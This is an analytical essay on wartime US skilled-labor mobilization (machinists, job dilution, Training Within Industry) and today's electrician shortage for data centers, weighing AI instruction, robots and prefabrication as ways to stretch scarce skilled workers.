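Suppose a hypothetical country installs 100 machine tools a month, making 40 and importing 60. If a war stops half of the imports, its own builders have to raise monthly output from 40 to 70 to restore the old total. That would take about ten months at the 1939 to 1942 growth rate, and the arms plants would still not have received any extra machines. It would take longer if the lost imports included types that nobody in the country makes.

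## How the United States found machinists from 1940 to 1943

Every extra machine tool needed someone to run it. Machinists traditionally spent about four years as apprentices, learning to read drawings, set up many kinds of machine and cut metal to close tolerances. Toolmakers usually needed more experience. Someone who began an apprenticeship when France fell in June 1940 would have finished in mid-1944. That was too late to help much, since Alexander Field's *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025) dates the peak of economic mobilization to November 1943. Arms makers therefore had to find people who already knew the trade or get by with people who had learned a small part of it.

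### What the aircraft industry needed

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimated Labor Requirements for the Aircraft Industry under the National Defense Program* (1940), one of the most detailed forecasts of the time, used confidential reports from manufacturers. The Bureau expected the number of people making airframes, engines and propellers to rise from 203,600 in October 1940 to 455,500 in August 1941. The industry would have to add about 25,000 people a month. At a steady percentage rate, the workforce would grow 8.4 percent a month and double in under nine months.

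*Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant*, a case study from the government training program Training Within Industry, reports that the engine maker Wright expanded its factory in Paterson, New Jersey, from 2,900 workers in 1936 to 18,000 about five years later. That workforce doubled roughly every two years, and the whole industry now had to grow more than twice as fast.

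About 61,000 of the new workers would go to subcontractors. The Bureau divided the other 190,500, who would work in the plants that did the final assembly, by skill:

| Extra workers by August 1941 | Airframe plants | Engine and propeller plants |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 68,600 | 9,100 |
| Semiskilled | 77,200 | 11,400 |
| Unskilled | 12,800 | 2,400 |
| Clerical and other | 7,500 | 1,500 |
| Total | 166,100 | 24,400 |

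These plants had 157,800 workers in October 1940. If the same shares applied, about 64,000 were skilled, and the plants needed to more than double that number in ten months. If they had hired only novices and promoted nobody, the skilled share would have fallen from about 40 percent to 18, and the number of less skilled workers per skilled worker would have risen from 1.5 to 4.5.

But the Bureau based its figure of 77,700 skilled jobs on shares from an earlier survey of how plants divided their work, so the requirement could change if plants divided it differently. The Bureau counted turret-lathe operators as skilled, for instance, although an unskilled operator could run a turret lathe once a skilled worker had set it up. It expected manufacturers to adapt their methods to the available workers, and thought this might lead to a substantial "dilution" of skills.

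### The draft took some of the machinists

Congress introduced the draft in September 1940, just as industry began hiring. The law forbade deferring whole occupations, so local boards decided case by case. According to The Pittsburgh Press' *Army may send skilled men back to work* (1941), defense officials complained that some boards kept taking valuable industrial workers even after the Selective Service System cautioned them in February 1941. By May, officials were considering asking Congress to let the president defer everyone in a vital industry. Roosevelt said the Army might send drafted craftsmen back to their jobs, and asked the War Department for a new survey of the skilled men in its ranks.

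Military planners had done little to prepare for this conflict. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959), the Army's official history of the subject, describes a 1922 bill that the War Department helped to draft. It would have let the president conscript men "without exemption on account of industrial occupation". Congress rejected the bill, but it remained the core of the department's legislative program until at least 1931. The department's 1924 mobilization plan did not address labor.

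The armed forces grew from 1.6 million people in 1941 to more than 12 million in 1945. In *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021) found that the draft took an average of 23 percent of the workforce at the war contractors they studied. From December 1942, a firm that had lost anyone to the draft had to file a "replacement schedule" that proposed a substitute for each drafted worker and estimated how long the substitute would take to become fully productive. The firm could also use the schedule to ask for exemptions. Managers usually received deferments. Fairchild and Grossman also treat industrial deferments as a way of recruiting, presumably because men were attracted to jobs that kept them out of the Army.

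The shortage of machinists caused by the draft was largely avoidable. Training a new machinist took years, but the government could have kept an experienced one at his lathe by not drafting him. Some conflict was inevitable because the Army needed mechanics too, but a system like the replacement schedules could have started in 1940. AI, had it existed, could have kept the records and suggested whom to defer, but local boards would still have had to agree to exempt one man and draft his neighbor.

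### Splitting up the trade

Job dilution means splitting a skilled trade into narrow tasks that briefly trained workers can do. In 1940 the government needed 350 more lens grinders, whose training took 60 months. The Training Within Industry program cut this to less than four months, according to AllAboutLean, a manufacturing methods website that summarizes the program's final report. *How to Quickly Multiply Skilled Workers*, a consultant's article, describes how staff found that much of the work was fairly easy. Novices learned fourteen of the easier operations, and the existing lens grinders concentrated on the most difficult ones. For each operation, an experienced worker identified the few "key points" that determined whether the result was good.

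The novices trained in one-fifteenth of the usual time but learned only part of the old trade, so the method depended on having enough experts for the hardest operations. The figures come from the program's own account of its success and may somewhat overstate the improvement.

In metalworking, much of the skill was built into the equipment. To drill four holes in a bracket, a machinist measures and marks their positions, clamps the bracket, drills, and checks the result. With a jig, which holds the part and guides the drill, a novice can put in the bracket, close the clamp and pull a lever. A fixture similarly holds a part in the right position under a cutting tool. Special-purpose machines carry out a whole sequence of cuts.

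A toolmaker has to make the jig first. As an invented example, suppose the jig takes 200 hours to make and replaces half an hour of a machinist's time on each bracket with six minutes of a novice's.

| Brackets needed | Skilled hours without a jig | Skilled hours with a jig | Novice hours with a jig |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 200 | 10 |
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

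The jig saves 96 percent of the skilled labor on 10,000 brackets, but on 100 brackets it takes four times as much skilled labor as drilling without it. A change to the bracket may also mean making a new jig, so dilution suits long runs of a stable design. The method does little for work that differs every time, such as repairs or making jigs.

Dilution reduced the need for machinists but increased the need for toolmakers, and moved that need to the start of the critical path. If an aircraft needed 1,000 such jigs, they would take 200,000 hours to make, or a year's work for 100 toolmakers. A factory with only 50 toolmakers would wait two years for the full set, however many novices it could hire. The Bureau listed toolmakers among the main occupations that both airframe and engine plants lacked. Walter Reuther's observation in 1940 that many of the car industry's toolmakers were partly idle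 was therefore potentially more valuable than his count of idle machines.

AI could shorten this stage by designing the jigs, and might find designs that are quicker to make. It could also help a novice work without a jig by checking each measurement as he goes. This would matter more for small orders, where a jig costs more than it saves.

### Promoting the workers they had

Employers also filled skilled jobs by promoting semiskilled workers, a practice known as upgrading. Training Within Industry's *More Production Through Training* advised each plant to assess its current workers before hiring new ones. It recommended planned promotion from job to job, rotation, and extra instruction on and off the job.

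Upgrading let a plant fill its vacancies with people who needed much less training, though it still had to hire the same number. The Bureau estimated that airframe plants needed 11,300 more skilled assemblers for tanks, fuselages and wings, and 33,700 more semiskilled assemblers. If the plants filled all the skilled jobs by promotion, they had to hire 45,000 semiskilled assemblers. Vocational schools gave many beginners a short course before they started, and Training Within Industry considered these courses valuable for production work.

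Promotion took the best operators off their machines, however, and the new workers needed supervision. In December 1940 William Gomberg, an industrial engineer for a dressmakers' union, sent the car workers' union a memorandum on defense production. It cited a consulting engineer who said some aircraft foremen had as many as 150 men under them, which would leave about three minutes for each man in an eight-hour shift. Gomberg was arguing that managers, not unions, were to blame for the delays, and he admitted that his examples still needed documentation.

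### Longer hours and new recruits

The quickest way to get more skilled work was to lengthen the working week. A machinist who works 48 hours instead of 40 supplies 20 percent more labor, if fatigue doesn't slow him down. The Bureau calculated that a further program of 24,000 bombers would require an average of 308,000 workers in airframe and subassembly plants for two years at 40 hours a week. At 48 hours, the same work would require about 257,000. Spreading it over three years at 40 hours a week would require only 205,000.

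Officials recommended paying defense workers a bonus to give up their vacations. Running more shifts was harder, because it required more people. The Pittsburgh Press reported government figures in May 1941 showing that about 75 percent of the machines in the machine-tool industry ran one shift, 20 percent ran two, and 5 percent ran around the clock. If running around the clock means three shifts, the average was 1.3. Putting every machine on two shifts would have taken about 54 percent more operators, many of them skilled. The figures are surprisingly low for an industry that had more than doubled its deliveries in 1940, and they may have been out of date. But they suggest that a shortage of labor, or the builders' reluctance to hire, limited output in these shops more than a lack of machines did.

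In 1940 and 1941, employers could still recruit from the unemployed. After that, the armed forces took more than ten million people, twice as many as were out of work at the end of 1941. Most of the additional workers therefore had to come from groups that employers had overlooked or turned away, including women, teenagers and older people. The Army also arranged what Fairchild and Grossman call temporary reinforcements: foreign workers, soldiers and prisoners of war.

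### Training Within Industry

The National Defense Advisory Commission set up Training Within Industry in August 1940. The program taught supervisors to train and manage others, so one instructor could indirectly reach many workers. Its bulletin *How to Train Production Operators* (Training Within Industry, 1940) asks the experienced worker to recall his own first day on a new job before he trains someone else.

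Instructors were usually businesspeople whose employers had lent them to the program. Each took a 50-hour course in teaching one of three modules, then returned to their home area and visited firms in the order the firms had applied. At each firm, they taught groups of at most ten supervisors in five two-hour meetings. They began with a demonstration, and in the later meetings the supervisors showed how they would apply the method to jobs from their own shops.

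The job instruction module taught supervisors how to train a new worker. It drew on a method that American shipyards had used in the First World War. In this method, the trainer shows the task, explains it, has the learner do it, and checks the result. The job relations module covered motivating workers and settling disputes, and the job methods module covered simplifying the work. The content was deliberately basic, and supervisors carried the main points on a pocket card.

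By 1945 the program had trained 1.75 million people with a staff that never exceeded 415. It cost about $155 million in 2020 dollars, or less than $90 per person. If each person took one ten-hour module, the training took 17.5 million hours, roughly as many as 8,750 people work in a year.

Only 8 percent of the 6,056 firms that Bianchi and Giorcelli count as trained received a training module before 1943. Machine tool output peaked in 1942, so the training program can't explain much of the early expansion. The bulletins and the work on lens grinding may have spread some of the ideas sooner.

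### What the training did for firms

Bianchi and Giorcelli compared these 6,056 firms with 5,519 others that applied but never received training. They followed the firms from five years before the training to ten years after it. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, measures how much more the trained firms changed than the untrained ones:

effect = (trained after − trained before) − (untrained after − untrained before)

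If the trained firms' sales rose from 100 to 130 and the untrained firms' from 100 to 120, for example, the estimated effect would be 10. This estimate is fair only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the training. That is plausible here, because a firm's chances of getting training depended largely on whether its area had enough instructors. Before the training, the two groups also had similar characteristics and the same trends in sales and productivity.

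| Trained firms compared with untrained | First year | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 5.3 percent higher | 21.7 percent higher after eight years, 16 percent after ten |
| Productivity | 6 percent higher | 27 percent higher after ten years |

Among firms that received a single module, job relations had the largest effects. Firms that took it had fewer strikes and spent more on bonuses and on-the-job training. Firms that took job instruction spent more on regular maintenance and less on repairs and injuries. Bullard, which lost about half of the workers it hired in the early 1950s, might have gained more from job relations than from job instruction.

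Ninety percent of the trained firms survived for ten years, compared with 64 percent of the untrained. That gap seems too large for a few short courses to explain, and part of it may arise because a firm had to stay open long enough to be trained. The performance estimates are more reliable, since they mainly compare firms that survived the whole period, and they changed little when Bianchi and Giorcelli tested how far the closures could have distorted them. In a comment on the study, Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main results and found that they held up with different samples and estimation methods. They used the same data, so they couldn't detect errors in the original records.

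The study measures the performance of whole firms, mostly after the war, and does not show how quickly a novice learned to run a lathe. It is still some of the best evidence on how much good instruction and management can add. A gain of 6 percent in the first year is useful but far smaller than the threefold gain from better-run organizations that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI. However, AI could instruct every worker all day, which is far more than ten hours of classes. The result therefore gives their estimate little support but doesn't refute it.

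### Was the rapid reorganization efficient?

Field argues that American industry became less efficient, although many people assumed from the rapid growth in munitions output that it had become much more so. He measures total factor productivity, which corresponds to the remainder that Ristuccia and Tooze attribute to efficiency, and he uses the same weights of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labor.

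Field finds that manufacturing productivity rose by 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941 and then fell by 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), he reports that it fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, or about 11 percent in total.

He mainly blames the sudden change in what factories made. A worker who had spent years making car transmissions lost part of the benefit of that experience when the plant switched to tanks, and each new product needed new tooling. In 1942 shortages repeatedly stopped production, and firms hoarded materials. In a passage from his book quoted in a review on the history site Bunk, he adds that they sometimes hoarded labor. This made sense for each firm, because a machinist it let go might be impossible to replace, but it left skilled workers idle while other plants needed them.

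The economist Robert Gordon disagrees, arguing that the mobilization laid the foundations for postwar growth. One piece of evidence for this is that the cost of making particular weapons fell steeply as manufacturers gained experience. Field replies that costs can fall for every product while productivity falls overall, if manufacturers keep switching to new products that start out expensive. B-29 bombers, for example, cost about three times as much as the B-24s that preceded them. Suppose a plant that made 300 B-24s now makes 100 B-29s with the same labor and capital. Productivity is unchanged if a B-29 is worth three B-24s, but has fallen by a third if it is worth only two. There was no market to establish the bombers' relative value, and wartime statisticians assumed that munitions prices were flat.

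Peter Meyer also objected that Field counts an hour of a novice's work the same as an hour of a machinist's, so hiring many novices would lower Field's measure even if everyone worked as well as their experience allowed. Field answers that women were often better at small-parts assembly, and that much of the men's experience no longer applied. Both points have some merit, but they apply more to assembly than to toolmaking or precision grinding, where general skill matters more.

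The fall in productivity between 1941 and 1948 is also weak evidence about the war years. Field's measure of capital grew by 6.75 percent a year, which lowers estimated annual productivity growth by 2.0 percentage points. That measure includes factories the government built for the war, which still added about 32 percent to private manufacturing capital in 1948. If many of these factories were underused by then, measured productivity would be low in 1948 even if the factories had been efficient in 1944. The estimates for 1941 to 1944 avoid this problem but depend more on how bombers are valued.

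Field's results also seem to conflict with the large efficiency gains that Ristuccia and Tooze found between 1929 and 1944. Part of the difference is that their period includes the 1930s, when Field also finds rapid gains. They also studied only metalworking, which made most of the weapons and had the longest production runs.

Field is probably right that manufacturing as a whole did not become more efficient during the rush of 1942 and 1943, but output can grow quickly even while efficiency falls. If a plant where 100 machinists make 100 engines a month hires 300 novices, each half as productive, it will make 250 engines a month. Output per worker falls by almost 40 percent, yet the Air Force gets two and a half times as many engines. This inefficiency does little harm while millions of people are unemployed, but much more once the Army wants the same 300 people, as it did by 1943.

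## Whether AI direction or robots can do an electrician's work

Wartime dilution suited factories that made thousands of identical parts, but electricians mostly work on buildings, and no two are quite alike. A new arms plant, power station or data center can't open until electricians have wired it, and American builders say they can't find enough of them. Data centers are a good current case because their owners have plenty of money and are in a hurry.

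### How many electricians are missing

Electricians held about 821,000 American jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), an employer survey that leaves out the self-employed, gives 757,220. The Bureau expects the number of jobs to rise by 75,900 over ten years, or about 7,600 a year. It expects about 72,700 openings a year in total, of which about 65,000 arise because people retire or move to other occupations.

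Trade groups do not always distinguish new jobs from openings to replace workers who leave. Sherwood, testifying to Congress for electrical contractors, said the country needs 80,000 net new electricians a year. That is more than ten times the growth the Bureau projects but close to the 81,000 openings in its previous projection, so the figure probably counts replacements as additions. Associated Builders and Contractors, another trade group, estimates that the construction industry needs 349,000 more workers in 2026. Fortune (2026) cited this estimate in an article on the shortage of electricians, though the estimate covers every construction trade. Both groups represent employers, who benefit when the government pays for training and more people apply for jobs.

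Official pay figures show no sign of a severe national shortage. The median electrician earned $63,190 in May 2025, 9 percent more than the median for all construction trades. But these figures would be slow to reveal a shortage, because they combine three years of surveys and leave out overtime, shift premiums and many bonuses, which data-center contractors use to attract workers. Skillit, a hiring platform with an interest in the matter, finds that data-center jobs pay about 32 percent more than other construction work, according to Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*.

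The best public estimate of the extra demand comes from CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by a Washington think tank. It puts the electricians' work in an AI data center at about 1,800 hours per megawatt, and the power that such centers will need by 2030 at about 50 gigawatts. If builders had to add all of that from nothing, the work would come to:

50,000 megawatts × 1,800 hours = 90 million hours, or 45,000 years of full-time work

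Over five years, that would occupy about 9,000 electricians at a time, roughly 1 percent of the trade. The power stations and lines that supply the data centers would need more electricians, but even five times as many would be only about 5 percent of the country's total. CSIS also projects a need for 63,000 to 140,000 additional skilled workers across all the trades involved by 2030, depending on how fast AI spreads.

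The shortage is much worse in some places. At 1,800 hours per megawatt, a one-gigawatt campus needs 900 electricians for a year, and builders often choose sites near small towns. According to *The DATA CENTER Surge*, an article from the electricians' union IBEW, several local branches face single projects that need two to four times their whole membership. One union official said that few people can do the work and that money is moving the same group around the country. In a 2026 survey by two construction organizations, 58 percent of firms said data centers had increased the competition for workers.

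### How fast the trade can train more

Apprentice numbers are growing quickly. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) reports that registered programs served 480,399 construction apprentices in 2025, up from about 308,000 in fiscal year 2021. The electricians' union had more than 52,000 apprentices in its main construction program by early 2025, according to its newspaper, The Electrical Worker (2025), up from about 36,000 in 2020. Independent Electrical Contractors, a trade group of mostly non-union firms, counts 67,670 non-union apprentices and says they are half of the national total, which would put that total at about 135,000.

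According to Independent Electrical Contractors' *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Growth Accelerates, but Construction Workforce Gap Persists*, construction programs had between 313,000 and 336,000 active apprentices in fiscal 2025 and produced between 38,000 and 43,000 graduates, about one for every eight apprentices. If electricians finish at the same rate, registered programs graduate roughly 16,000 or 17,000 electricians a year. Other people enter the trade through contractors' own courses or after working as helpers.

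An electrician's training takes at least 8,000 hours on the job, and the usual union program takes 10,000. An apprentice who works 60 hours a week for 50 weeks a year would complete 8,000 hours in two years and eight months instead of four years. Longer hours would also get more work from licensed electricians, as they did from wartime machinists. An analyst quoted in Quartz (2026) says that no hiring strategy or pay rise can expand the supply of qualified electricians much in the near term, which is too pessimistic for a state at war.

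Retaining apprentices would add electricians sooner than recruiting more. Only about 45 percent of registered apprentices complete their programs, according to a study that Quartz cites. If 70 percent did, the same intake would produce over 50 percent more electricians. The first of these additional electricians would qualify within a year, because some apprentices quit when they have nearly finished. CSIS blames low starting pay and expensive housing for many of the losses. A government could spend money to fix both problems, which AI instruction would do little to address.

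CSIS considers the shortage of instructors the tightest limit on training. An electrician with data-center experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year, while teaching jobs often pay $50,000 to $70,000. Higher teaching pay would attract more instructors but take electricians off building sites. AI could teach electrical theory, drawings and the building code, so that human instructors could concentrate on workshop training.

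Some of the shortage arose because nobody expected the work. A branch of the boilermakers' union in southwestern Pennsylvania took on no apprentices for four years while its members watched power plants close, according to Fortune (2026). It is now assembling a class of over 200 and wants more. Apprentices who sign up today could also misjudge demand. Someone who began a five-year program in early 2025 will qualify in 2030, but Goldman Sachs expects data-center demand to level off from 2027. Like the tool builders of 1950, apprentices would face less risk if someone guaranteed the work.

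### Which projects were late

The best-known report of a delay concerns Oracle, which is building data centers for OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028* (2025) cites unnamed people who said Oracle had moved some completion dates from 2027 to 2028, largely because of shortages of labor and materials. Oracle denied it. Jonathan Koomey, a researcher who has advised large data-center owners, told Fortune (2025) that such shortages were perfectly plausible, but he was not describing any site he had inspected.

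Broader counts of late projects mostly point to other causes. The research firm Sightline Climate expects delays at 30 to 50 percent of the 140 large data centers due to open in 2026. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists the firm's reasons as limited power, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment. In 2025, 26 percent of 110 projects were late, according to Latitude Media (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that SynMax, which studies satellite images, sees possible delays at 40 percent of sites, though the companies deny it. Satellite images can't show whether a delay comes from a shortage of electricians or of switchgear.

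SemiAnalysis, which sells its own database of data centers, disputes the larger claims. Over six months, its forecast of the capacity that the biggest cloud companies will have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent. Its forecast for capacity that other firms build and rent out changed by less than 5 percent. The two accounts may be compatible, because Sightline compares projects with developers' announced dates, which are often optimistic, while SemiAnalysis compares its forecast with its own earlier one, which may already have allowed for delays.

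The clearest case of a delay due to a shortage of electricians is in homebuilding in Abilene, Texas, the site of OpenAI's first Stargate campus. One local contractor can pay electricians about $20 an hour, while the data center can offer $35, plus overtime and a daily allowance. According to TechSpot's *AI data centers are delaying Texas housing projects by hiring away electricians*, homes there now take up to two months longer to finish. Meanwhile, the campus's first two buildings had power within a year of the start of work in the second quarter of 2024.

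The well-funded project therefore got its electricians, while home construction was delayed. A mobilizing government could likewise draw electricians to arms plants by paying more or by postponing other construction. Redirecting a tenth of the country's electricians would supply about 82,000, nine times as many as CSIS's figures imply for data centers. Some would need further training. CSIS notes that many experienced tradespeople have never worked on the high-density power systems in a modern data center, but someone who can already bend conduit and read drawings should learn such work much faster than a beginner.

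Licensing slows electricians' moves between states, because most states require a license and don't automatically accept another state's. Texas has agreements that make it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licenses. The Texas Tribune reports that state lawmakers told the licensing department to make as many of these agreements as it could, provided the other state's training and testing were comparable. States could shorten this part of the delay through such agreements, without new physical capacity or AI.

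### Dividing up the work

A large enough mobilization would need more electricians than the country has, so redirecting them from other work would not be enough. It would then matter how much of their work someone else could do. The ratings below are rough judgments based on the duties the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for electricians and on how apprentices learn them.

| Task | Knowledge needed | Practiced hands needed | Limits from licensing or safety rules |
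|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the job | High | Low | A licensed person usually takes responsibility |
| Reading drawings | High | Low | Few |
| Pulling cable | Low to medium | Medium, plus strength | Trainees can do it under supervision |
| Terminating (connecting the cable ends) | Medium | High | Trainees can do it under supervision |
| Testing | High | Medium | Strict where the test needs power on |
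| Finding faults | High | Medium | Often strict |
| Working near live equipment | High | High | Very strict |

AI could already help a lot with the first two tasks, and AGI could presumably do them. It could turn a drawing into a list of cables, lengths and connection points, and tell each worker what to do next. Pulling cable is mostly physical labor that a novice can learn in days, though pulling too hard or bending the cable too sharply can damage the insulation without leaving a visible mark.

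Terminating wires is harder to hand over to a novice. The worker has to strip the insulation without nicking the metal, seat the conductor fully and tighten the connection to a set torque. A loose connection can overheat months later. If a novice has a 99 percent chance of making each connection correctly, a switchboard with 200 connections has about a 13 percent chance of being free of faults (0.99^200). At 99.9 percent, the chance is about 82 percent. AI could use a camera to detect a wire on the wrong terminal, and a wrench that records torque could reveal a loose screw, but both could miss a nick hidden inside the connector.

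Testing and fault-finding depend heavily on reasoning from measurements, which suits AI, but the person holding the meter still has to put the probes in the right place. American safety rules generally require workers to switch equipment off before they work on it, and allow only specially trained people near parts that stay live. A government could waive a license requirement in a day, but the work would still be dangerous. A novice's mistake on a live switchboard could kill him before AI could warn him, and might also destroy equipment that takes years to replace.

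An invented job illustrates the possible savings. It takes electricians 100 hours: 10 for planning and drawings, 50 for pulling cable and mounting equipment, 20 for terminating, and 20 for testing, faults and live work. In the second row of the table, novices do the pulling and mounting at two-thirds of an electrician's speed and need an hour of supervision for every five hours they work. In the third row, AI guidance lets them do the terminating as well, at half an electrician's speed, and halves the supervision they need.

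| Who does the work | Electrician hours | Novice hours | Work done per electrician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians alone | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Novices pull and mount | 65 | 75 | 1.5 times |
| Novices with AI also terminate | 41.5 | 115 | 2.4 times |

If AI also did all the planning and the novices needed no supervision, the remaining 20 hours of testing, fault-finding and live work would limit the gain to fivefold. Reaching the tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect for physical output as a whole would require handing over half of that work too. Supervision rules could limit the gain sooner. A state that allowed only one trainee per licensed electrician on a job would forbid the arrangement in the second row, which uses 75 novice hours for 65 electrician hours.

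Companies have begun to split the trade in this way. Meta has committed $115 million to an academy that gives four weeks of paid training and guarantees a job on one of its data-center sites. Four weeks at 40 hours is 160 hours, 2 percent of the shortest apprenticeship. According to Quartz, graduates qualify for a narrower range of work than electricians do, so they would add to the number of people who can pull cable and mount equipment, and electricians would have more time for other work. How much time this frees depends on how many hours electricians now spend on simple work, which varies from site to site. If apprentices and helpers already do most of the pulling, the four-week recruits would mainly replace other trainees.

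### A trial of novices with AI advice

The best test of AI instruction would be a randomized trial with wiring, but the nearest good evidence comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks of four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. A randomly chosen half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Everyone attempted the same five practical tasks without a teacher, and the judges didn't know who had used AI.

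Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40 percent to finish with AI and 19 percent without. With so few finishers, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of finishing.

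They then pooled the results of all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it by about a quarter. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before they stopped. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average.

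Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, and 40 percent of the AI group never sent a model a picture of their work. Those who used AI most did not do better. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach some manual skills better than reading text, and that novices may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

The trial is fairly good evidence that giving beginners a chatbot does not quickly make them skilled. It is much weaker evidence about AI-directed labor, because a worker who gets continuous instructions would not need to know what to ask. The models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. A novice on a building site also has more help than the people in the trial did, with the right parts delivered, a drawing to follow and an electrician nearby.

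However, the people in the trial could try each task as often as they liked, and their mistakes wasted only time and materials. A crew with a deadline to switch on a substation has less room for error. The trial also measured whether people eventually succeeded, not how much correct work they did in a day.

Training organizations are adopting the technology without waiting for such figures. Google is paying for virtual- and augmented-reality lessons developed with the electrical contractors' association and the union's training body. According to Construction Owners' *NECA Highlights Expanded Funding for Electrical Workforce Training Programs* (2026), more than 70,000 apprentices should get access to this kind of technology. The lessons may well make apprentices better, but they do not shorten the apprenticeship, because apprentices still have to complete their hours on the job.

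A convincing trial would cost little compared with a late data center. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred beginners to learn from AI glasses, instruction videos or a human electrician, and have each wire an identical panel. They would measure correct connections per hour, hidden faults, and the minutes an expert needed to fix the mistakes. If the beginners with glasses performed nearly as well as second- or third-year apprentices after a month, the case that AI removes the shortage within months would look much stronger, at least for new buildings.

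### What robots can do

Robots have to do the same tasks on a site that changes every day. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* says some humanoid robots are ready for fairly basic work, such as simple assembly and inspection, and are close to having the dexterity to work near trained staff in industrial settings. The chart behind this assessment is adapted from one by Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids, so it is unlikely to understate what they can do. Finding a bad connection in a crowded ceiling is much harder than simple assembly.

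One reason for the gap is a lack of training data. Language models learn from trillions of tokens (short pieces of text), most of which people had already written for other purposes. The largest robot datasets contain at most about a million episodes, each a recording of one attempt at a task. An episode contains far more information than a token, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but someone has to produce every episode, usually by steering a robot by hand. Simulations are cheaper but often leave out unpredictable events, which are common on building sites.

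Price looks like a smaller obstacle. Average selling prices for robots were as high as $200,000 in 2024, about three years of a median electrician's pay. If a robot could do an electrician's job, contractors in Abilene would buy it at that price. They still compete for workers by offering overtime and daily allowances, which is some evidence that no such robot is on sale.

A video of a robot plugging in a cable shows that it succeeded at least once. A contractor also has to know how often it fails, how fast it works and how much help it needs. Suppose a robot pulls cable at half a person's speed for 20 hours a day, and so does 10 hours' worth of human work. If it gets stuck once an hour and someone needs 10 minutes to free it each time, the robot takes up 3.3 hours of human labor a day and saves a net 6.7. If it gets stuck four times an hour, freeing it takes 13.3 hours of labor, more than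 the 10 hours it replaces.

A modest improvement in reliability can turn a useless robot into a valuable one, so progress could look slow for years and then suddenly speed up. This is a reason not to base forecasts too heavily on what robots can do in 2026. Robots would also help most where skilled workers are scarcest, because a helper who could never do the wiring himself can still free a stuck robot.

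Machines built for one job may arrive on sites before humanoids do. Stanford University notes that other kinds of robot handle repetitive assembly and moving materials more effectively than humanoids. A machine that only drilled holes for ceiling brackets, for instance, could work from the building's digital plans and would not need fingers. But if drilling took up 5 percent of the crew's hours, a machine that did all of it would let the same crew do only about 5 percent more. It would take several such machines to make much difference, and the crew's remaining hours would increasingly go to terminating cables, testing and finding faults.

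People could also operate robots from a distance, as companies already do with humanoids to collect training data. An electrician in Ohio could work through a robot in Texas, even if the robot had no skill of its own. This would ease the local shortages that seem to cause most of the trouble today, but it wouldn't add to the total supply of skilled labor unless it also saved the hours electricians now spend traveling. The robot's dexterity would also limit what work the electrician could do.

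### Moving the work into a factory

Builders can avoid many of these difficulties by moving work off site. In prefabrication, workers assemble racks of conduit, wired panels or whole electrical rooms in a workshop, and a crew on site bolts them down and connects them. *Opportunities and Obstacles in the AI Data Center Market*, an article in the electricians' trade magazine EC&M, describes contractors turning to off-site manufacturing because skilled electricians are scarce.

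Prefabrication is the modern form of job dilution. In a warm, well-lit workshop, each person can work at waist height and repeat a few operations all day, with jigs to hold the parts. Someone who could not wire a building might assemble an electrical panel very well after a few weeks. Inspectors can test each unit before it leaves the workshop, while faults are still easy to reach.

Data centers suit this method because they contain many copies of the same equipment. Suppose a campus needs 500 identical power units, and wiring each one on site takes electricians 40 hours, or 20,000 hours in all. In a workshop, novices do most of the assembly, and electricians spend 4 hours inspecting each unit and 6 hours connecting it on site. With another 1,000 hours to design and test the first unit, electricians spend 6,000 hours, a saving of 70 percent. For only 10 units, the workshop method would take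 1,100 electrician hours instead of 400.

These numbers are invented, but prefabrication, like the wartime jigs, is worthwhile only for long runs of a stable design. It would help less in old factories that a government wants to convert to weapons production, because their wiring differs from place to place and often isn't where the drawings show it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that electricians often find new buildings simpler to work in than existing ones, where the wiring is harder to reach.

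Prefabrication would also make AI and robots more useful. AI could quickly turn a building's plans into standard units, check that they fit together and write the instructions for each workstation. Robots work best where the same part arrives in the same position every time, and a workshop is much closer to this than a half-finished building is. A firm could start with novices at the benches and replace them one operation at a time as robots became reliable enough, without waiting for a machine that can do everything an electrician does.

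The most promising approach for a state that must mobilize quickly is probably to build new plants from a few standard designs, prefabricate as much of the wiring as possible, and reserve electricians for connecting, testing and repairs. Within a year or two, this could let each electrician do several times as much, mostly using methods that contractors already know. But the prefabricated units would need switchgear and transformers, and builders already wait much longer for some of this equipment than for electricians.

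## Why transformers and gas turbines take years to deliver

In mid-2025, American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks, about two and a half years, for a large power transformer. These machines change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances or supply a factory. Large gas turbines, which drive the generators in gas-fired power stations, take longer. Judging by the production plans of GE Vernova, one of the three main makers, a buyer who joined its queue in autumn 2026 would get a turbine in about mid-2031.

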